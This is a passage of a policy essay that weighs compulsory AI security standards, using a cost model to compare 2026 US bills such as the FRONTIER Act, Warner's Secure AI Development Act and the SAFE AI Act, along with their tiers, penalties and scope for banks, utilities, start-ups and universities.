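Senator Adam Schiff makes the political version of this argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he wrote that Congress had failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves. He welcomed the large AI companies' requests for regulation but wanted the law to cover every company. In the model, a careful company would rather spend $3.47 million if its competitors have to do the same, which may explain why such a company would ask for a rule.

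### Old rules and empty checklists

Even if companies spend too little, a standard helps only if following it makes systems safer. A common objection is that AI changes faster than rules do.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, shows how a rule can become outdated. The July text, which Trahan has since revised, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a dangerous capability requires that much computation today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, a developer could reach the same capability in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a ninth of the threshold. The July text would also require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to review the threshold at least every two years, but the official could only raise it.

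Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* avoids this problem by defining frontier models by what they can do. A board of officials and outside experts would develop tests for these abilities and reassess them periodically. The definition should last longer, but a developer would find it harder to tell whether it applied. The definition also covers a model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities, and nobody can list every possible modification.

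Rules that state principles become outdated more slowly than rules that specify numbers. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, and it applies to an AI agent as well as it did to a shared mainframe.

Checklists cause a different problem, because staff who are busy collecting proof of compliance have less time to look for attacks. Craig Riddell of Wallarm feared this would happen to model reviews. The Gordon-Loeb example shows how much waste a mandate can tolerate. Suppose a rule makes the firm spend $3.47 million instead of $1.24 million, but some of the extra $2.24 million goes on paperwork that stops no attacks. Society breaks even if a third of the extra money buys real security:

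- useful spending: 1.24 + 0.75 = 1.98
- expected losses: 20 ÷ (1 + 1.98) ≈ 6.71
- total cost: 3.47 + 6.71 = 10.18, the same as without the rule

If others stand to lose $30 million, a mandate could therefore do some good even if almost two-thirds of the extra money were wasted, but if they stand to lose $1 million, it could do good only if almost none were wasted.

Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). This weakens the case for compelling companies to keep provenance records for text from the open web, because an assessor has no original to compare the records with. The case for compelling companies to limit what an agent can read is stronger, because a tester can check the limit by asking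 the agent for someone else's record.

### Too few officials and too many secrets

Evidence on patch deadlines suggests that organisations comply more when they are required to, though many federal agencies missed other deadlines. Enforcement requires staff who understand AI, and the US government has few of them. CISA has lost a third of its staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint about the main House bill. The bill's July text would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to produce three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

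Money would help. Roll Call reported that an earlier draft by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, from fiscal 2027 to 2029. The FRONTIER Act would also pass much of the work to private assessors that the government licenses and the developers hire. This would reduce the number of officials needed, but it would give the assessors a reason to please the developers. To counter that, assessors would have to show independence from the industry, and the Under Secretary could revoke a licence.

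Staffing is a much bigger obstacle for rules that cover ordinary businesses than for rules that cover only AI developers. A handful of developers might need a dozen assessments a year, but the United States has roughly 4,300 banks. If a specialist took two weeks to examine one bank's AI agents, and so could examine 25 banks a year, yearly examinations would require about 172 specialists. Examining each bank every three years would require about 57, which federal and state regulators could probably find between them.

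Compulsory standards are harder to defend when the tests are secret, because a company cannot check a result from a classified benchmark or easily challenge a decision based on it. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, a bipartisan group of House members asked what "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo.

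Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But the government can keep the questions secret and still give a company a fair hearing. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its American wind farms. Congress could also let experts with security clearances review the rest.

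Warner's bill goes partway. Outside experts on the board would get top-secret clearances, and a developer could contest the need to register its model. However, the bill has no process for resolving disputes over test results, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The FRONTIER Act handles this better. A final emergency order from the Commerce Secretary to stop work on a model would have to state its factual basis and the conditions for lifting it.

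Civil-liberties groups are also concerned about what the government does with the power and information it gains. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticised NSPM-11 for telling agencies to respect rights without explaining how. EPIC was writing about agencies' own use of AI, and it favours more regulation. But a law that made companies log every prompt would raise the same issue, so it would need limits on who could read the logs and for how long.

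### Costs, competitors and milder measures

Fixed costs burden small firms most, as defence contractors have complained. In the Gordon-Loeb example, a firm that stood to lose only $1 million from a breach would spend nothing on security, because its first dollar of spending would save it just 50 cents. If others stood to lose another $9 million, the best amount to spend would again be $1.24 million, which is more than the breach would cost the firm. Some firms would close rather than pay. That may be the right outcome for a novelty chatbot business that endangers others and cannot afford to stop, but it would be a bad one for the only hospital in a county.

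The objection about foreign competition is that compulsory standards would slow American developers while Chinese open models remained free to download. Obernolte said Congress must act "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argues in a draft statute that a patchwork of state rules is especially hard on start-ups and open-source developers. A single federal rule would largely answer his argument.

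How much compulsory standards slow developers depends on what the standards require. Warner's bill would give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release, but a developer could use the same three weeks for its own final tests. Protecting model weights from theft need not delay a release, and it stops foreign competitors from getting the model for free. The standards would leave a gap for foreign models, but Congress could close part of it by regulating how American companies use any model, wherever it comes from.

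Supporters of compulsion also have to show that milder measures would not be enough. If courts made the firm in the example pay the whole $30 million, it would choose to spend $3.47 million on security even without a rule. But victims may never learn whose system failed, and the firm may go bankrupt before it pays. If it expected to pay only a tenth of the harm, it would spend about $1.55 million. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes an October draft from a House Democrat that would make it easier to sue AI developers. Such a law would make firms expect to pay for more of the harm they cause, and it would work best against large companies that can afford to pay damages.

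Insurers could reward good security with lower premiums, as the US Department of Homeland Security has hoped. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) models this approach with attackers who respond to firms' defences, which makes the outcome less certain. If insured firms become harder to attack, criminals may turn to uninsured ones.

Sharing information costs even less. In July, Schiff and three other members of Congress introduced a bill to let AI companies and researchers exchange warnings about security threats, particularly distillation by foreign rivals (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Warnings help companies that want to protect themselves, but they don't make a company spend money on security if it would rather not.

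King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. FINRA is arguably not a mild measure, because brokers generally have to join and a federal agency oversees it. An AI body without compulsory membership and federal oversight would depend on its members' goodwill.

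### Five designs and the bills that use them

Legislators have options besides advice and a full set of compulsory rules. The main designs are voluntary adoption, disclosure, duties that rise with risk, rules about outcomes, and compulsion with a subsidy. Recent federal bills include examples of all five, and two go further.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would require | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
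| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Young, Kelly | The NSA writes guidance | Voluntary adoption |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Obernolte, Trahan | Developers publish and follow a risk plan; the largest face more checks | Disclosure and tiered duties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Developers keep the ability to shut down powerful systems | Outcome-based |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner | Developers give the NSA early access; infrastructure operators get subsidised testing | Compulsion with subsidy |
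| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Developers get approval before release | Licensing |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Models meet government standards; officials test them inside companies | Compulsory standards |

Voluntary guidance can work better than the argument about underspending implies, because it can make security cheaper. If good advice makes each dollar twice as effective, the firm that would lose $10 million spends slightly less, about $1.08 million, but its chance of a breach falls from 22.4% to 15.8%. This is the best argument for the bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, described in ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. But guidance gives the firm no reason to count other people's losses. Voluntary testing has a similar weakness, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported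 doubts about what developers would get in return for giving the government early access to their models.

Disclosure relies on customers, investors and officials to act on what they read. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would publish a plan that covers the protection of unreleased weights, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check whether they had. Developers could redact details that would help an attacker. An audit against a company's own plan means little if the plan is weak, so the July text would also have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements. It would make an important improvement on California's SB 53 by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, even if no one was hurt.

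Tiered duties put most of the cost on companies that can do the most harm. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", Ripon Advance reported. The July text uses a company's size over the preceding three years as a rough measure of risk.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on new models and on serious incidents |
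| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a plan, hire an auditor, register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo independent assessments at least every six months |

A company has to pass both financial thresholds, one for spending and one for sales, to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, though its weights would be just as useful to a thief as those of a company with sales. Spending alone would be a better measure.

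Rules that set outcomes let companies choose how to meet them, so they should stay relevant as technology changes. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A regulator could test this with a drill. The bill might conflict with NSPM-11's rule against off switches that a supplier can use without the government's approval. A switch that needed consent from both the supplier and the government might satisfy both rules, though it would be slower in an emergency. Outcome rules are harder to apply to rare disasters, since years without a theft do not prove that a developer's defences are good. A small business may also prefer a list of steps to a goal it does not know how to reach.

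A subsidy would help firms that cannot afford to comply. In the Gordon-Loeb example, the government would have to pay 75 cents of every dollar before the firm would choose to spend $3.47 million, which would cost the government about $2.6 million. If the firm were also required to spend that amount, the subsidy could be smaller, because it would only need to keep the firm in business. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026) discusses financial incentives and common standards together for hospitals, utilities and banks.

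The penalty in Warner's bill needs revision. A developer that failed to give the NSA access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's security guidance. If the NSA took a month to write that guidance, the developer could owe $3 million for advice it would be free to ignore. The developer could avoid the penalty by withdrawing the model and giving access within seven days of a warning.

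Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would do the most to restrict developers. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published on 4 December, Hashim judged SAFE the strongest of the current frontier bills. The bill would let the Commerce Department limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim's main criticism was that most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would start only after 18 months. The delay would give officials time to hire staff and write standards, but those standards might be out of date by the time they took effect.

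None of these bills seemed likely to pass in 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). President Trump remained opposed to regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, plan bills on independent testing and liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026), but Trump could veto them.

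Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, has been another obstacle. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE draft and the revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

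The White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The administration opposes regulation, but this request is close to what the FRONTIER Act would require. A statute, however, would remain in force after the administration leaves office.

### Hard cases of scope

The case for compulsory standards is strongest for frontier developers. The theft of a frontier developer's most capable model could harm millions of people who are not its customers. These companies can also afford good security, and there are few enough of them for a small office to supervise. The objection that rules become outdated is also strongest for them, because their systems change fastest. This is a reason to prefer standards that specify outcomes and are reviewed often over a fixed list of controls.

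A privately owned water utility could also do great harm to others, but it may lack the money or expertise to comply with a standard. A rule that costs $60,000 a year would come to $20 per customer for a utility with 3,000 customers, and 20 cents for one with 300,000. For the smaller utility, the best option is to make the rule compulsory and subsidise the cost. A short rule could allow an AI system to recommend changes to the chemicals in the water but require a person to approve them.

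Warner's bill would let infrastructure operators use a subsidised facility at the NSA to test their systems against a frontier model before its public release. A large utility could learn whether the model can break into its pumps before criminals have access to it. A small utility would probably have nobody to send, but the companies that make its control software could use the facility too.

None of the risks our community bank creates would meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But a leak from the bank's AI agent could hurt thousands of customers. Most of the remedy is cheap, and regulators already have power over the bank's security. They could require every bank to limit a customer-service agent to the logged-in customer's record. This requirement is narrow enough to test and would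 cost our bank about $15,000.

Putting the duty on the vendor would often be cheaper. If 200 banks rented the same software and each paid $15,000 for the limit, they would spend $3 million. If the vendor could build it in once for $300,000, the cost would be $1,500 per bank. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should place the cost on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply, which here is the vendor. Each bank would still have to switch the limit on.

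A start-up that adapts a foreign open model is much harder to classify. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a model's total computation includes its original training and any later changes. Suppose a Chinese developer used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train an open model, and an American start-up with ten employees adapted it with another 10²² operations. The adapted model exceeds the threshold, although the start-up did less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It is unclear whether the start-up has "trained" a frontier model and must therefore publish a report and disclose incidents. If the original training had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the start-up would clearly be exempt, even though its model might be just as dangerous.

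An emergency order against the original model would not necessarily stop the start-up either. It would cover adapted versions but bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knew of the order and acted together with them. An independent start-up might be none of these. Duties based on use would reach it more reliably. If it sold an agent to banks, the banks' regulators could require tests of what the agent discloses, wherever the model came from. But nobody could make the start-up prove that the original training data had not been poisoned, because it never had that data.

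A university laboratory would seldom reach the computing threshold. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would complete about 10²⁴ in a month, or 1% of the threshold. A big university easily passes the revenue thresholds, but few if any universities spend $1 billion on AI development in three years. Rules to prevent the theft of weights would also make little sense for a model that the researchers intend to publish.

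Warner's definition could still cover the laboratory, because it depends on capability and has no exemption for size. If the researchers altered an open model to study its hacking ability, they might have to give the NSA access 21 days before releasing it or risk fines of $100,000 a day. Early access might be reasonable for that experiment, but the fine would be ruinous for a small research group.

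A better approach would be to adapt the rules for biology research. Universities that take certain federal research money have to follow safety guidelines for work with altered genetic material, and a local committee reviews the riskier experiments. Congress or the funding agencies could attach similar conditions to AI grants. A team testing agents designed to break into computers would have to show that the agents cannot reach the internet, while a student building a harmless classifier would not have to fill in any forms.
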